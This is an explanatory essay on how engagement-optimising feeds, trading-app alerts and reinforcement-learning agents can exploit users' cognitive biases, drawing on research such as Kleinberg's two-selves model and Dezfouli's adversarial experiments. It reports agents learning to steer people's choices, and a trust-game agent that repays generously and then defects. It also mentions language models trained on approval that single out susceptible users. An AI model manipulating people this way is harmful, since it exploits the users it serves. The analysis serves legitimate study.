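# How engagement-optimising systems can exploit users' cognitive biases

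## Engagement, optimisation and cognitive bias

Engagement-optimising systems are programs that choose what to show people, and often when to show it, to increase what companies call engagement, which is measured activity such as clicks, time spent, return visits, trades or thumbs-up ratings. Social media feeds, trading apps and chatbots often rely on such systems. Their users have cognitive biases, meaning that their judgements and choices depart from some standard in regular ways. A design that exploits a bias can raise engagement as much as one that helps the user, and sometimes more. A system tuned only on engagement figures may therefore end up exploiting biases, even if nobody at the company intended it.

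Stock alerts are a simple example. From February 2017, an online broker sent its customers short phone messages repeating public information about a single company, such as "$HRI shares up over 5.0%". Arnold, Pelster and Subrahmanyam (2020) studied more than 20 million of these messages in *Attention Triggers and Investors' Risk-Taking*. Customers clicked on 8.2% of them. After 1.39% of the messages, or more than a quarter of a million, the recipient traded the named stock within 24 hours, and the median gap between message and trade was 1.35 hours. The alerts also raised the leverage of those trades (the multiple by which a position magnifies gains and losses) by 19 percentage points, compared with customers who had received no message about the stock. Returns per trade did not change significantly, though Arnold and colleagues note that trading costs from frequent messages could still hurt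 long-run results.

That broker worked from a template and picked the recipients itself. Suppose the app picked them instead, and learned from which alerts people opened. One investor tends to open messages about falls in shares she owns and to ignore the rest. Within weeks she gets mostly messages about falls. She opens them, and on some days she sells. This requires only a log of opened and unopened messages, not any notion of fear or loss in the app. The log doesn't record whether selling did her any good.

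### How the system chooses

X, formerly Twitter, has published large parts of the code behind its "For You" feed, so outsiders can follow a working system step by step.

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that when someone opened the feed in 2023, the software first gathered roughly 1,500 candidate posts, about half of them from accounts the user followed. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) puts the number at about 1,700 for a version updated in 2025. In the alert app, the candidates would be every stock whose price has moved enough to mention, plus the option of sending nothing.

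A model then predicts how likely the user is to respond to each candidate in various ways. X's (2026) description of its current feed lists fifteen such responses, including liking, replying, reposting, clicking, following the author and blocking the author. The engineers have removed the hand-written features that used to guide the model, which now relies on the user's history of likes, replies and shares. The list also includes dwelling, or pausing on a post while scrolling. The 2023 release did not seem to predict dwelling. In *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, the Knight First Amendment Institute approved of this omission because optimising for pauses promotes material that people cannot help staring at but would never choose to share.

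A score then combines the predictions. X multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Actions such as blocking or reporting carry negative weights. In 2023 a reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5. Suppose the model predicts a 20% chance of a like, 5% of a retweet and 1% of a reply for post A, and 5%, 1% and 3% for post B. Post A scores 0.285 and post B 0.44, so B appears higher in the feed. In August 2026 X published new weights, which reduced the reply weight to 5.0. With that change alone, A scores 0.20 and B 0.185, so A now appears higher, even though the predictions are the same. Li and Gao likewise distinguish the predictions, which are forecasts, from the weights, which are the platform's judgement of what each response is worth. Engagement is a proxy objective here, meaning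 a measurable quantity that the company optimises in place of the user's benefit.

When a ranking algorithm adds up predicted engagements, enough predicted likes can make up for a lack of predicted replies, a property that Li and Gao call engagement fungibility. In their simulation of X's 2023 algorithm, changing the weights did not shift exposure away from posts linking to low-credibility sources, but a rule that held back posts with few predicted replies and quotes cut the low-credibility posts' share of exposure by about 8%. The simulation was calibrated on posts from the 2024 US election, and X has not run the rule on its users.

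After scoring the posts, the software lowers the scores of posts by repeated authors, sorts the results and shows the top ones. It logs what the user does, then uses the log to make the next prediction for that user and to retrain the model. The log is a skewed sample because it contains responses only to what the system chose to show, and because people click more on items near the top of a list, whatever those items are. A model trained on the log learns that tendency along with the user's tastes.

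Outsiders know more about this pipeline's overall structure than about its settings. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places in the 2025 code where the running system depends on a model, service, list or value that X did not release. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect.

### What each method can learn about a user

Companies build and tune these pipelines using several methods, often together, and the methods differ in what they can reveal about a person.

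Supervised prediction fits a model to past records. For the investor above, the model would detect that she opens alerts about falls, but not whether an alert caused her to sell, since she might have sold that day anyway.

A company can use an A/B test to find out whether a change to its product causes a change in users' behaviour. It assigns users at random to two versions and compares the averages, so that a difference in trading comes from the version rather than from differences between the users. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) ran an experiment with trading apps, reported in *Digital engagement practices*, and found that push notifications raised the number of trades by 11%. This result is an average over many people. A company can also compare subgroups, but a single test reveals little about how any particular investor responds.

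A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. For example, it might send several kinds of alert, record which ones get clicks, and send those more often while still occasionally trying the others. A contextual bandit also considers who the user is and the current situation, but it usually ignores the past and future of the user's relationship with the system. Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020) observe in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* that most recommenders use supervised learning or contextual bandits, and that both treat every visit as if it came from a new user.

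Reinforcement learning does not make that assumption. The system tries actions, receives a reward (the number it is trained to maximise) and shifts towards actions that led to more reward over a whole series of visits by the same person. Theocharous and colleagues show the difference with two measures, clicks per visit and clicks per visitor. A hard sell that gets one click from a user who never returns scores 100% on the first measure. A gentler sequence that gets two clicks over five visits scores 40%, but it gets twice as many clicks per visitor. A bandit tuned on clicks per visit would pick the hard sell.

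Reinforcement learning suits notifications because a person's decision to come back, or to switch notifications off, usually follows from a series of messages rather than a single one. *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this as a reason for using the method, and adds that optimising for the next visit can harm engagement in the long run.

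Such a system already runs at very large scale. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System*, describe the software that decides whether and when to send a notification on Douyin, a Chinese video app with over a billion users. It learns from logs of earlier decisions, and at each point it aims at the total, over the rest of the day, of

r⁺ − λr⁻

where r⁺ registers that the user became active, r⁻ registers a harm such as the user disabling notifications, and λ sets how much the harm counts. The operators can change λ later without retraining. In an A/B test the system raised the number of days on which users were active by 0.28% and lowered the rate at which they disabled notifications by 1.9%. So a longer view can teach a system restraint, at least the kind of restraint that keeps the channel open. A user who would rather spend fewer days on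 the app, but never gets round to changing the settings, still counts as a success.

### Biases and the standards they depart from

Theocharous and colleagues define cognitive biases as "systematic patterns of deviation from norm or rationality in judgment". Applying this definition requires specifying the norm. If the norm is the investor's return after costs, a sale prompted by an alert is a deviation whenever such sales lose money on average. If the norm is what she would choose with full information and time to think, the same sale might not be a deviation, because she may care about sleeping well as much as about returns. Whether a given bias is a mistake is disputed, and the answer depends on the norm.

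Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than an equal gain. Prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, expresses it with a value function. Let x be a change in wealth measured from some reference point, such as the price the investor paid. Then

v(x) = x^a for gains, and v(x) = −L(−x)^a for losses.

When the exponent a is below 1, each further dollar matters less than the one before. The multiplier L makes losses count more than gains of the same size. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) estimated median values of 0.88 for a and 2.25 for L from 25 graduate students' choices between gambles. With these estimates, a gain of $100 has a value of about 58 and a loss of $100 a value of about −129. Leaving aside the theory's separate treatment of probabilities, someone with these parameters would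 turn down a coin toss with $100 to lose unless the prize were at least $251. The comparison is with the ordinary standard of expected value, under which equal chances of gaining and losing $100 cancel out.

Overtrading is buying and selling more often than is good for the investor after costs. In *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (2000), Brad Barber and Terrance Odean studied 66,465 households with accounts at a US discount broker. Between 1991 and 1996, the households that traded most earned 11.4% a year, while the market returned 17.9%.

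Home bias is the tendency to hold far more domestic or familiar assets than diversification would suggest. *Investor Diversification and International Equity Markets* (Kenneth French and James Poterba, 1991) estimated that American investors kept about 94% of their share portfolios in American companies, and Japanese investors 98% in Japanese ones.

Present bias and confirmation bias also matter for apps and chatbots. Present bias is the tendency to prefer an immediate payoff to a larger, later one. A 2025 report by the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) cites research by several regulators that finds this bias in retail investors. The report covers digital engagement practices, which are the notifications, badges and prize draws that get retail investors to use a platform. Confirmation bias is the tendency to pay more attention to information that supports one's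 existing beliefs.

### Having a bias, copying one and profiting from one

People use the phrase "biased algorithm" for different situations. A model can have a bias of its own, which doesn't require any user to be biased and benefits nobody. Schedl, Lesota and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Cognitive Biases in the Recommendation Ecosystem*, tested a model that matches applicants to job advertisements. When they deleted adjectives from advertisements, the model began to reject applicants it had correctly accepted. When they took pairs that the model had wrongly rejected and swapped in adjectives from advertisements where it did well, 12.9% became matches. An advertisement for "a passionate dentist" describes the same job as one for "a dentist", so the adjective should not affect which applicants the model accepts.

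A recommender can also copy a bias from its users. Schedl and colleagues analysed a sample of music-streaming records in which Finnish artists made up 2.3% of the tracks but 17.0% of what Finnish users played. A recommender trained on the records gave Finnish users 16.6% Finnish music. It overshot for Brazilians, who played 14.1% Brazilian music and got 18.7%, and undershot for Australians, who played 7.7% Australian music and got 1.7%. Over twenty simulated rounds of recommending and retraining, the Finnish share fell to 13.2%. Preferring music from one's own country resembles home bias in investing, but it is hard to name a standard by which it hurts the listener, and a system that reproduces it has not exploited anyone.

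A company benefits from a user's bias only if the bias brings in engagement or money. A shop can list an expensive item first so that the next ones look cheap, even when they are overpriced. A trading app can benefit from biases that lead users to trade more if its income rises with the number of trades. Income rises this way under payment for order flow, in which trading firms pay a broker for sending them its customers' orders. *Predictive Data Analytics in Retail Trading* (Cielak, 2026) raises the concern that platforms use nudges and notifications to profit from behavioural biases in this way. IOSCO also reports that some regulators found trading platforms whose design may take advantage of investors' biases.

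Using a person's bias need not harm them. Theocharous and colleagues look forward to recommenders that fit the steepness of the value curve to each individual and "exploit human deviations from perfect rationality", and they want both customer and seller to benefit. Their example is an investor who buys only stocks she knows. A system with a model of her bias could make a diversified portfolio feel familiar by mentioning friends who hold similar ones. It could just as easily make a costly product feel familiar, depending on what it is rewarded for.

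Exploiting a bias means gaining engagement because of the bias in a way that leaves the user worse off by a stated standard. The imagined alert app has detected a pattern in its investor's behaviour, but calling this exploitation would require evidence that loss aversion makes her open the alerts, since she might simply want to keep an eye on her holdings. It would also require evidence that the trades that follow leave her worse off than she would have been without them.

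## Why behaviour is a poor guide to what users want

The imagined alert app sends its investor news of falling shares because she opens those alerts. Treating her taps as a sign of what she wants assumes what economists call revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they prefer. The economist Paul Samuelson made an early case for it in 1938, and it is often a sensible starting point. Someone who compares two phones for a week and then buys the more expensive one probably does prefer it. Platforms also have a practical reason to assume revealed preference, because they have vast records of clicks and viewing time but very little information about whether people were glad they saw what they did.

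Behaviour is a poor guide to what users want when impulse drives it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest loves chips will refill the bowl, although the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right. Kleinberg and colleagues model this mistake mathematically, with the host as a platform whose only aim is to make its users happy. They leave out advertising income and other commercial motives to isolate the harm that comes from misreading users.

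### Two selves in one session

The model divides a user into an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self, which looks ahead. (The paper's names for them are system 1 and system 2.) The user moves through a stream of items, such as posts or videos, and four quantities determine what happens:

- **Moreishness, p:** the probability that an item makes the impulsive self want another one.
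- **Span, q:** the probability, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested in more.
- **Value, v̄:** the average worth of an item to the reflective self while that interest lasts.
- **Outside option, W:** what the user could have gained by spending the time on one item elsewhere.

After each item, the impulsive self reacts first. If the item appealed to it, the user continues to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides, and the user leaves if that self has had enough. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, allowing for the risk that impulse will keep the user there too long.

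A session therefore has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is still interested, so the user stays whichever self is in control. Interest ends with probability 1 − q after each item, which makes this phase 1/(1 − q) items long on average. Each item is worth v̄ and uses up time worth W, for a net gain of v̄ − W. In the second phase the reflective self has had enough, but the user gets away only when an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, which bring no value and still cost W each. Adding the phases together gives the expected number of items, T, and the expected utility, S:

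T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, the user does not open the app, and both quantities are zero. The platform can observe T but not S.

The modellers assume that only the reflective self's preferences count as the user's own. Pleasure the impulsive self takes in an item therefore adds nothing to S unless the reflective self also values the item. A reader who thinks an evening of mindless scrolling can be a good evening will object to this modelling choice before reaching the mathematics.

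### Junk food and salad

When p is zero, the reflective self makes every decision. In that case, if the value of the items stays the same or rises, longer sessions mean the user is better off, and the user's behaviour shows what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such content to salad.

Junk food is the case where p is high. Suppose a platform can change only p, the moreishness of its content. As p rises, the second phase gets longer, so T goes up and S goes down. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in this case sessions are longest where the user's utility reaches zero. As long as a visit is worth anything to the user, the platform can lengthen it by raising p a little. Once p passes the point of zero utility, the user quits altogether. Engineers tracking session length would see steady improvement and then a sudden collapse.

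Moreishness is not always bad, because the things that make a video hard to turn off can also make it more enjoyable. Suppose the reflective self wants five items on average, W is 1, and the value of an item is 2 + p, so value rises with moreishness. Utility climbs from 5 when p is zero to about 6.5 when p is 0.55, with sessions of about six items. It then falls to zero at a p of about 0.9, with sessions of more than 14 items. Session length rises throughout, even while utility is falling.

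Sessions can also be too long when no impulse is involved. Suppose a user can learn a repair from two good videos worth 4 each or from five padded ones worth 2 each. With p at zero and W at 1, the short course has a utility of 6 and the long one a utility of 5, but a platform that maximises viewing would choose the long one. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, whenever the content that maximises session length is worse for the user than the best available, it either has higher moreishness or combines a longer span with a lower value. Padding wastes the user's time without relying on a self-control problem, so a gap between engagement and benefit is not enough to show that a platform has exploited a bias.

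They also prove a result in the platform's favour. If no content has a moreishness above α, and the value of all content lies within β of some level v₀, then maximising session length costs the user at most

2βT* + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

where T* is the length of the session that is best for the user. With α and β both at 0.05, v₀ at 2 and a best session of five items, the loss is at most about 0.6, out of a utility of roughly 5. A platform that served only salad could safely optimise engagement. The theorem leaves open whether any real platform does.

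### A worked example

Platforms usually choose a mixture of content. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if each item comes at random from one of several sources, the feed behaves as though its p, q and v̄ were the weighted averages of the sources' figures. For example, a feed might mix science videos with celebrity gossip. Both have a span of 0.8, so the user wants five items whatever the mixture. W is 1. The science videos have a moreishness of 0.2 and a value of 2, while the gossip has a moreishness of 0.9 and a value of 1.5.

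In an even mixture, p is 0.55 and v̄ is 1.75. The user watches 5 + 0.55/0.45, or 6.22 items, and gets a utility of 0.75/0.2 − 0.55/0.45, or 2.53. The same calculation for other mixtures gives:

| Share of gossip | Moreishness | Value | Items per visit | Utility per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 2.00 | 5.25 | 4.75 |
| 25% | 0.375 | 1.875 | 5.60 | 3.78 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 1.75 | 6.22 | 2.53 |
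| 75% | 0.725 | 1.625 | 7.64 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 1.50 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

An A/B test of the 75% mixture against pure science would show 45% longer sessions. A team that trusted revealed preference would launch the mixture and believe it had helped its users, when it had removed about 90% of the value they got from a visit. Even a well-intentioned team could make this mistake, because none of its metrics would reveal it. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that an independent browser plug-in that re-ranked the feed on the user's behalf, using only past activity, would also end up favouring whatever held the user's attention.

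The design of an app can raise moreishness even if the content stays the same. Autoplay does this by removing the moment when the reflective self could step in. Kleinberg and colleagues also extend the model to menus of suggested videos, where the effect is less obvious. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of triggering the impulsive self, a menu of five has a 67% chance of triggering it. A longer menu gives the reflective self better options but makes it less likely to be the one choosing. The menu that maximises engagement therefore tends to be longer than the one that is best for the user, although the paper includes an example where it is shorter.

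### The inversion problem

In the model, a platform could not solve this problem by collecting more records of session length. If content has a value of 3, a moreishness of 0.5 and a span of 0.75, and W is again 1, sessions average five items and the utility is 7. If the moreishness and span are swapped, sessions still average five items, but the utility is 1. Moreishness and span play interchangeable roles in determining how long a session lasts, so the two kinds of content produce the same distribution of session lengths.

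Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, argue that this difficulty affects most algorithms trained on human behaviour. They distinguish pure prediction problems, where the behaviour itself is what matters, from inversion problems, where the goal depends on an unrecorded mental state that must be inferred from behaviour. They compare this inference to sonar, which measures how long a sound takes to return. Converting that time into a distance requires knowing how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water. Inferring preferences from clicks likewise requires a theory of how preferences produce clicks. This need is easier to overlook because a click, unlike a sonar ping, seems to have an obvious meaning.

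Their main illustration is a fictional "smart" pantry that restocks itself according to what its owner eats. The owner has a weakness for Doritos and limits it by buying only a few small bags. The pantry orders bigger bags, then more of them, and the owner eats them all. Its predictions are correct every time and its maker gains nothing from selling snacks, but it still fails its owner because it is built to treat what the owner will eat as what the owner wants in the house.

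Poor self-control is one reason behaviour differs from what users want. Another, Kleinberg and Mullainathan note, is that people try too few new things, so their past choices understate how much they would enjoy variety. A recommender that doesn't correct for this will keep offering them familiar things.

An audit of Facebook by Agan, Davenport, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2022) provides evidence from a working system. In the United States, the feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower than posts by friends of the user's own race, even after the auditors accounted for the user's interest in the content. In India, it did the same with Hindu and Muslim friends. Yet when asked, users said they wanted to see both groups' posts about equally. Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends, which people use more deliberately, did not show the same pattern. In a laboratory version of a recommender,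 putting people under time pressure seemed to increase the bias. These results fit the idea that the feed had learned from automatic behaviour, but the two Facebook tools differ in other ways too, so comparing them can't settle the cause.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan argue that data alone cannot solve inversion problems, but they don't prove it. The review *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* reports a closely related proof by Mindermann and Armstrong. They showed that even a complete description of what a person would do in every situation does not determine what the person wants, unless one already knows how rational the person is. Someone who watches gossip until two in the morning may love gossip and be choosing well, or may want to sleep and be choosing badly. Infinitely many combinations of goals and ways of pursuing them fit the same behaviour,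 and a preference for simple explanations doesn't single out the right one. Inferring what people want therefore requires an assumption about how they go wrong, such as the two-selves model.

A partial remedy is to compare actions that differ in how automatic they are. Clicking on an article takes little thought, while reading it to the end or commenting usually takes more. If some type of content gets many clicks but few complete readings, the clicks are probably a poor guide to its value. Kleinberg and Mullainathan warn that giving more weight to the slower actions would reduce the bias without removing it, since even those actions are partly automatic. Estimating the remaining bias would require a mathematical theory of automatic behaviour, but psychological findings mostly give only the direction of an effect, such as that people stereotype more when they act without thinking. Adding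 more objectives doesn't solve the problem either if they all measure behaviour. X's feed, for example, combines predictions of fifteen user responses, many of which can be impulsive.

### Are fast reactions easier to predict?

*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) starts from the inversion problem and tries to explain how a gap arises between what algorithms optimise and what people want, need or value, and why it grows. Lerman calls this structural mismatch "functional misalignment" because the system is working as its designers intended. Lerman attributes it to a bias in the data towards fast reactions, to feedback loops in which those reactions become new training data, and to collective effects, such as political polarisation, that emerge when millions of people use the same system.

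Emotional responses are faster, more frequent and more alike across people than considered judgements. Lerman infers that they are easier to predict, and that a system trained to predict behaviour will therefore learn to rely on them. If this is right, a recommender would drift towards junk food even when salad was equally available, because it could predict the response to junk food more accurately.

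Lerman supports the inference with earlier research and presents no new data. One cited paper, *The myopia of crowds* (Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues, 2017), analysed 250 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, to find out what determines which answers people pick as the best. The results suggest that people do not evaluate all the available answers. Lerman concludes from this work that people rely more on mental shortcuts as the amount of information grows, and that this makes their behaviour more predictable. But choosing an answer on a technical website differs from scrolling through a feed, and considered behaviour can also be predictable, such as reading the same newspaper every morning. A direct test would compare how accurately one model predicts the same people's impulsive and considered choices.

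Part of the argument holds even if the claim about predictability is wrong. People perform quick actions far more often than slow ones, so quick actions will make up most of the log whether or not they are easier to predict. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also expect the more automatic measures to be more plentiful.

Lerman also argues that better prediction will not close the gap and may widen it, because a system that perfectly maximises engagement has succeeded at the task it was given. The two-selves model supports this in the junk-food case. A crude optimiser might stop at the even mixture of science and gossip, while a better one would continue until the user was about to leave. With salad, the better optimiser would serve the user better. Lerman describes the mismatch as systematic, but Kleinberg and colleagues prove only that it occurs with some kinds of content. Which kinds dominate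 a given feed has to be measured.

### The case for trusting behaviour

A defender of behavioural data can reply that what people do is often a better guide to what they want than what they say in surveys. Someone may claim to want documentaries because it sounds good, and then watch gossip every night. The viewing may be better evidence because it takes up their evening, whereas a survey answer takes almost no effort. Surveys also produce orders of magnitude less data than platforms get by recording activity. Kleinberg and Mullainathan accept that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones, sometimes substantially, in predictable situations where people have had plenty of practice. They define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately, and concede that nobody can hope to measure "true" preferences.

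Much of this reply is compatible with the two-selves model, in which some behaviour does reflect what users want. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, so that decision is evidence of utility in a way that session length is not. In the earlier example of the science and gossip feed, if people's outside options were spread evenly between 0.5 and 2, about 94% of them would open the all-science feed, 60% the even mixture and 38% the mixture with 75% gossip. Moving from the all-science feed to the 75% gossip feed would raise the average visitor's session from 5.25 items to 7.64, but average viewing across everyone, including those who stayed away, would fall from 4.9 items to 2.9. A platform that measured only its visitors would therefore mistake the change for an improvement.

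A reminder to pause, placed in the feed, can provide similar evidence because it gives the reflective self a chance to take over. People who still want more will carry on, while those who stayed only on impulse will tend to leave. If many leave straight after the reminder, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest, the content is probably moreish. A small survey can help interpret the large behavioural record, even if it is too small to rank individual posts. In the model, if satisfaction first rises with session length and then falls, the content is both highly valuable and highly moreish.

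The decision to open the app is good evidence of what users want only if they can judge what a visit will be worth to them. The model assumes that they can on average and leaves out habits that form over time. An app can also bypass the decision. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a video embedded in another platform, which a person can come across without choosing to visit the platform it came from. A push notification plausibly has a similar effect, since it shows an item to someone who had not decided to look. If so, an alert the investor opens is weaker evidence of what she wants than an unprompted visit to the app.

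## How a learning system finds a bias nobody told it about

The alert app imagined earlier ends up sending its investor mostly news of falls, even though it has no theory of loss aversion. It needs only different messages to try, a number to raise, and a rule for repeating whatever raised it. The app's engineers may discover this pattern only when they read the messages it sends.

### Selection through repeated tests

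A company that keeps running A/B tests already works this way. Its staff supply the variants, and the winner of each test becomes the base for the next, so small gains compound. If ten successive winners each raise the number of opened alerts by 4%, the total increase is 48%.

Testing also affects which kinds of design survive. In an invented example, a team tests 40 changes to its alerts, ten of which happen to work through a bias. Five of those ten win their tests, but only three of the other 30 do, so the team keeps eight changes. Changes that work through a bias were a quarter of those tested but are more than 60% of those kept, even though nobody on the team favoured them. This result depends on the assumption that such changes win more often.

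One such change won a test in August 2015 on StubHub, an American website for reselling event tickets. Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020) analysed the test in *Price Salience and Product Choice*. Until then the site had shown prices with all fees included. During the test, half of its American visitors saw the fees, about 15% of the ticket price, only at checkout. The experiment covered several million people in ten days. The researchers found that visitors who saw the fees late were about 14% more likely to buy and spent about 21% more. StubHub then began showing fees only at checkout across the whole site.

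At least 28% of the extra revenue came from people choosing more expensive seats. Someone who picks a $100 ticket and then sees a $15 fee could go back and look for an $87 ticket, which would cost about $100 with its fee. Visitors who were shown the fee late went back to other listings more often than the rest, but many paid the higher price. Blake and colleagues assume that loss aversion or another bias leads some people to complete the purchase, and they also mention the effort of searching again. The experiment did not distinguish between these explanations, but StubHub could choose the design that earned more from the revenue figures alone.

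A design that exploits a bias can also fail its test. Blake and colleagues contrast StubHub with a large German cinema that hid a surcharge for 3D films until checkout. Hiding the surcharge led more customers to begin a purchase, but more also dropped out when they saw the full price, and the two effects cancelled out. Choosing designs by sales would therefore have given the cinema no reason to keep hiding the surcharge.

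The StubHub test shows that experiments on real customers spending their own money can select a design, but not that they can invent one. Revealing fees late in a purchase was an old idea, and StubHub had done it until 2014. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, a law article about manipulative interface designs, suggests that such designs are "presumably proliferating" because firms' A/B tests have shown them to be profitable. This remains a presumption because firms keep most of their tests secret. The law can also change which designs succeed. According to Deceptive Patterns, a website that collects research and cases on such designs, the attorney general of Washington, D.C. sued StubHub in August 2024 over practices that included hidden fees.

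### An agent trained against a model of people

An A/B test can choose only among variants that somebody has thought of. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built a system that instead worked out its own way of steering people's choices, and then tried it on volunteers.

Their first task came from Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. A person chooses 100 times between two options and learns after each choice whether it paid a small reward. Before each choice, a schedule determines whether one option, both or neither will pay. The aim is to make the person choose one option, the target, as often as possible. The schedule must assign exactly 25 rewards to each option, so it cannot simply give the target more. Dan and Loewenstein count about 6 × 10⁴⁶ such schedules, not counting those that react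 to the person's choices.

Dezfouli and colleagues began with the recorded choices of 484 people who had done the task under ordinary schedules. They fitted a recurrent neural network to the records, meaning a model that carries a summary of the past from one step to the next. On each trial t, the network updated its summary with the latest choice and reward, then gave a probability π_t(a) to each possible choice a. Training minimised

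−Σ log π_t(a_t)

where a_t is what the person actually chose. Minimising this sum makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under the model. The summary contained only ten numbers, and the researchers had not assigned any of them to a bias.

They then froze the network and trained a reinforcement-learning agent against it. The agent received the network's summary and the number of rewards it had already assigned to each option, then set the rewards for the next trial. It earned its own reward each time the simulated person chose the target. The researchers tried 18 combinations of settings, trained the agent for up to 900,000 iterations, and scored the candidate agents over 2,000 simulated games. They needed a simulated person because volunteers could not have supplied that much practice.

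Finally, 157 new people, recruited online, did the task. The network tracked each person's choices and passed a summary to the agent, which set the next rewards. On average, these people chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 50% expected from someone with no preference. The agent had reached 76.4% with the simulated person. It may have done better there because the people whose data were used to build the model differed from the people tested.

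### How the agent did it

In simulated games, the agent assigned the target's rewards to trials when the person was likely to choose it. It typically began with a run of rewards on the target. Once the person had settled on the target, the agent rewarded it only occasionally, which was enough to maintain the preference and saved rewards for later. The agent used up the other option's 25 rewards on trials when the person was almost certain to choose the target and would never see them.

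If the person strayed from the target, the agent put rewards on it more often for a while. Another tactic worked on simulated people who often switched back and forth. After trying the other option and getting no reward, they usually returned to the target on the next trial, so the agent put a reward on the other option for that trial.

These tactics depended on how people in particular respond. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an agent against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of what each option is worth, and that agent steered the algorithm to the target 73.4% of the time. Each agent had found weaknesses specific to its opponent. When the researchers swapped the opponents, the agent trained on human data steered Q-learning to the target only 55.2% of the time, and the agent trained on Q-learning steered the simulated human there 58.1% of the time.

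The human weakness may not have been a cognitive bias in the usual sense. The agent controlled the evidence, and a careful statistician who had seen many payouts from the target and few from the other option might also have favoured the target. Dezfouli and colleagues describe the patterns in their network as implicit generalisations of the traditional biases, and leave the relationship between the two to future work. The experiment therefore shows that a system can find and use a regularity in human choice without being given a description of it, but not that the regularity was a named bias such as loss aversion.

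### Mistakes and misplaced trust

A second experiment tested response inhibition, the ability to hold back a habitual action. People saw 350 shapes one after another and had to press the space bar for all except the 10% that were "no-go" shapes. Dezfouli and colleagues modelled the behaviour of 770 people who had seen the no-go shapes at random moments, and trained an agent to cause as many errors as possible by changing only the order of the shapes. The 139 people who faced the agent's order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 under random order.

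This agent received no information about each participant. It found an order that worked on people in general, which spread the no-go shapes over the whole task but put more of them towards the end, when people made more mistakes. Putting them all at the end would probably have failed, because people would have needed to stay alert only briefly. The increase of about two errors is modest, and the analysis left out anyone who made 32 or more, so the result applies to fairly attentive participants.

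The third experiment was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a human investor received 20 units and could give any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter tripled that amount, and the trustee chose how much to pay back. The agent played the trustee. Dezfouli and colleagues built their model from 232 people whose trustee had repaid at random, then trained two agents that differed only in their reward.

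One agent played the trustee and was rewarded for its own earnings. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than a trustee repaying at random. At first it repaid generously, up to 75% even when the investor had handed over very little, then it cut repayments sharply and paid nothing in the last round. Nobody had programmed it to build trust and then abuse it. It learned to do so because early generosity raised later investments and its reward covered the whole game.

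The other agent's reward was smaller the more the two players' total earnings differed. If the investor hands over I units and the trustee repays a fraction f of the tripled sum, both end the round with the same amount when

20 − I + 3If = 3I(1 − f)

For I = 10 this gives f = 1/3, and both players finish with 20. For I below 5 no repayment can make their earnings equal, so this agent also began with high repayments, to encourage investments large enough to allow an even split. It used the same model of how people come to trust as the self-interested agent, but in the investors' favour. Against 155 people it produced a smaller gap in earnings than either random repayment or the self-interested agent.

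### When the reward is engagement

In all three tasks, the researchers specified the behaviour they wanted. The tasks were also short, and the stakes were tiny. Participants got $0.40 for taking part and, in the first task, a bonus of one cent per reward, up to 50 cents. People may explore less carefully for a cent than they would with their savings. Other researchers have since built an audit method on these tasks, but the original experiments measured steering in a laboratory, not harm to a product's users.

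The same training could optimise for engagement if only the reward changed. In the alert app, the agent would earn 1 whenever the investor opened a message. The company would still set the target, but opening more messages may be good or bad for the investor. The agent would keep any schedule that got more messages opened, whether it worked by sending useful messages or by frightening her. Users often benefit from an app they use more, whereas Dezfouli's volunteers had nothing to gain from preferring the experiment's target.

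Dan and Loewenstein give a benign example of the same scheduling problem. A seminar organiser knows which guest lecturers are the most interesting and has to spread them over the year to keep attendance up. A feed can space out its best posts in a similar way. Users may then see more good posts, or they may just scroll through more dull ones looking for the next good one. As in the two-selves model, time spent does not show which has happened.

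Other differences between the laboratory and a product make steering people easier in some ways and harder in others. A company doesn't have to reward both options equally, so it can use cruder means. It can also learn directly from millions of users and treat each of them differently, and some language models trained on users' approval have learned to single out susceptible people. But users can leave, they have other sources of information, and a feed offers far more than two options, which makes the effect of any one choice harder to learn. A laboratory test closer to a real product would reward the agent for keeping people at a task, let them stop whenever they liked, and pay them for time spent on something else.

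### Discovery and design

A company can also deliberately build a model of a bias into its system. Theocharous and colleagues proposed this for loss aversion in 2020. They wanted explicit models of other biases too, including present bias and the decoy effect, in which a clearly inferior third option changes people's preference between two others. They wrote that the industry had no such technology at the time.

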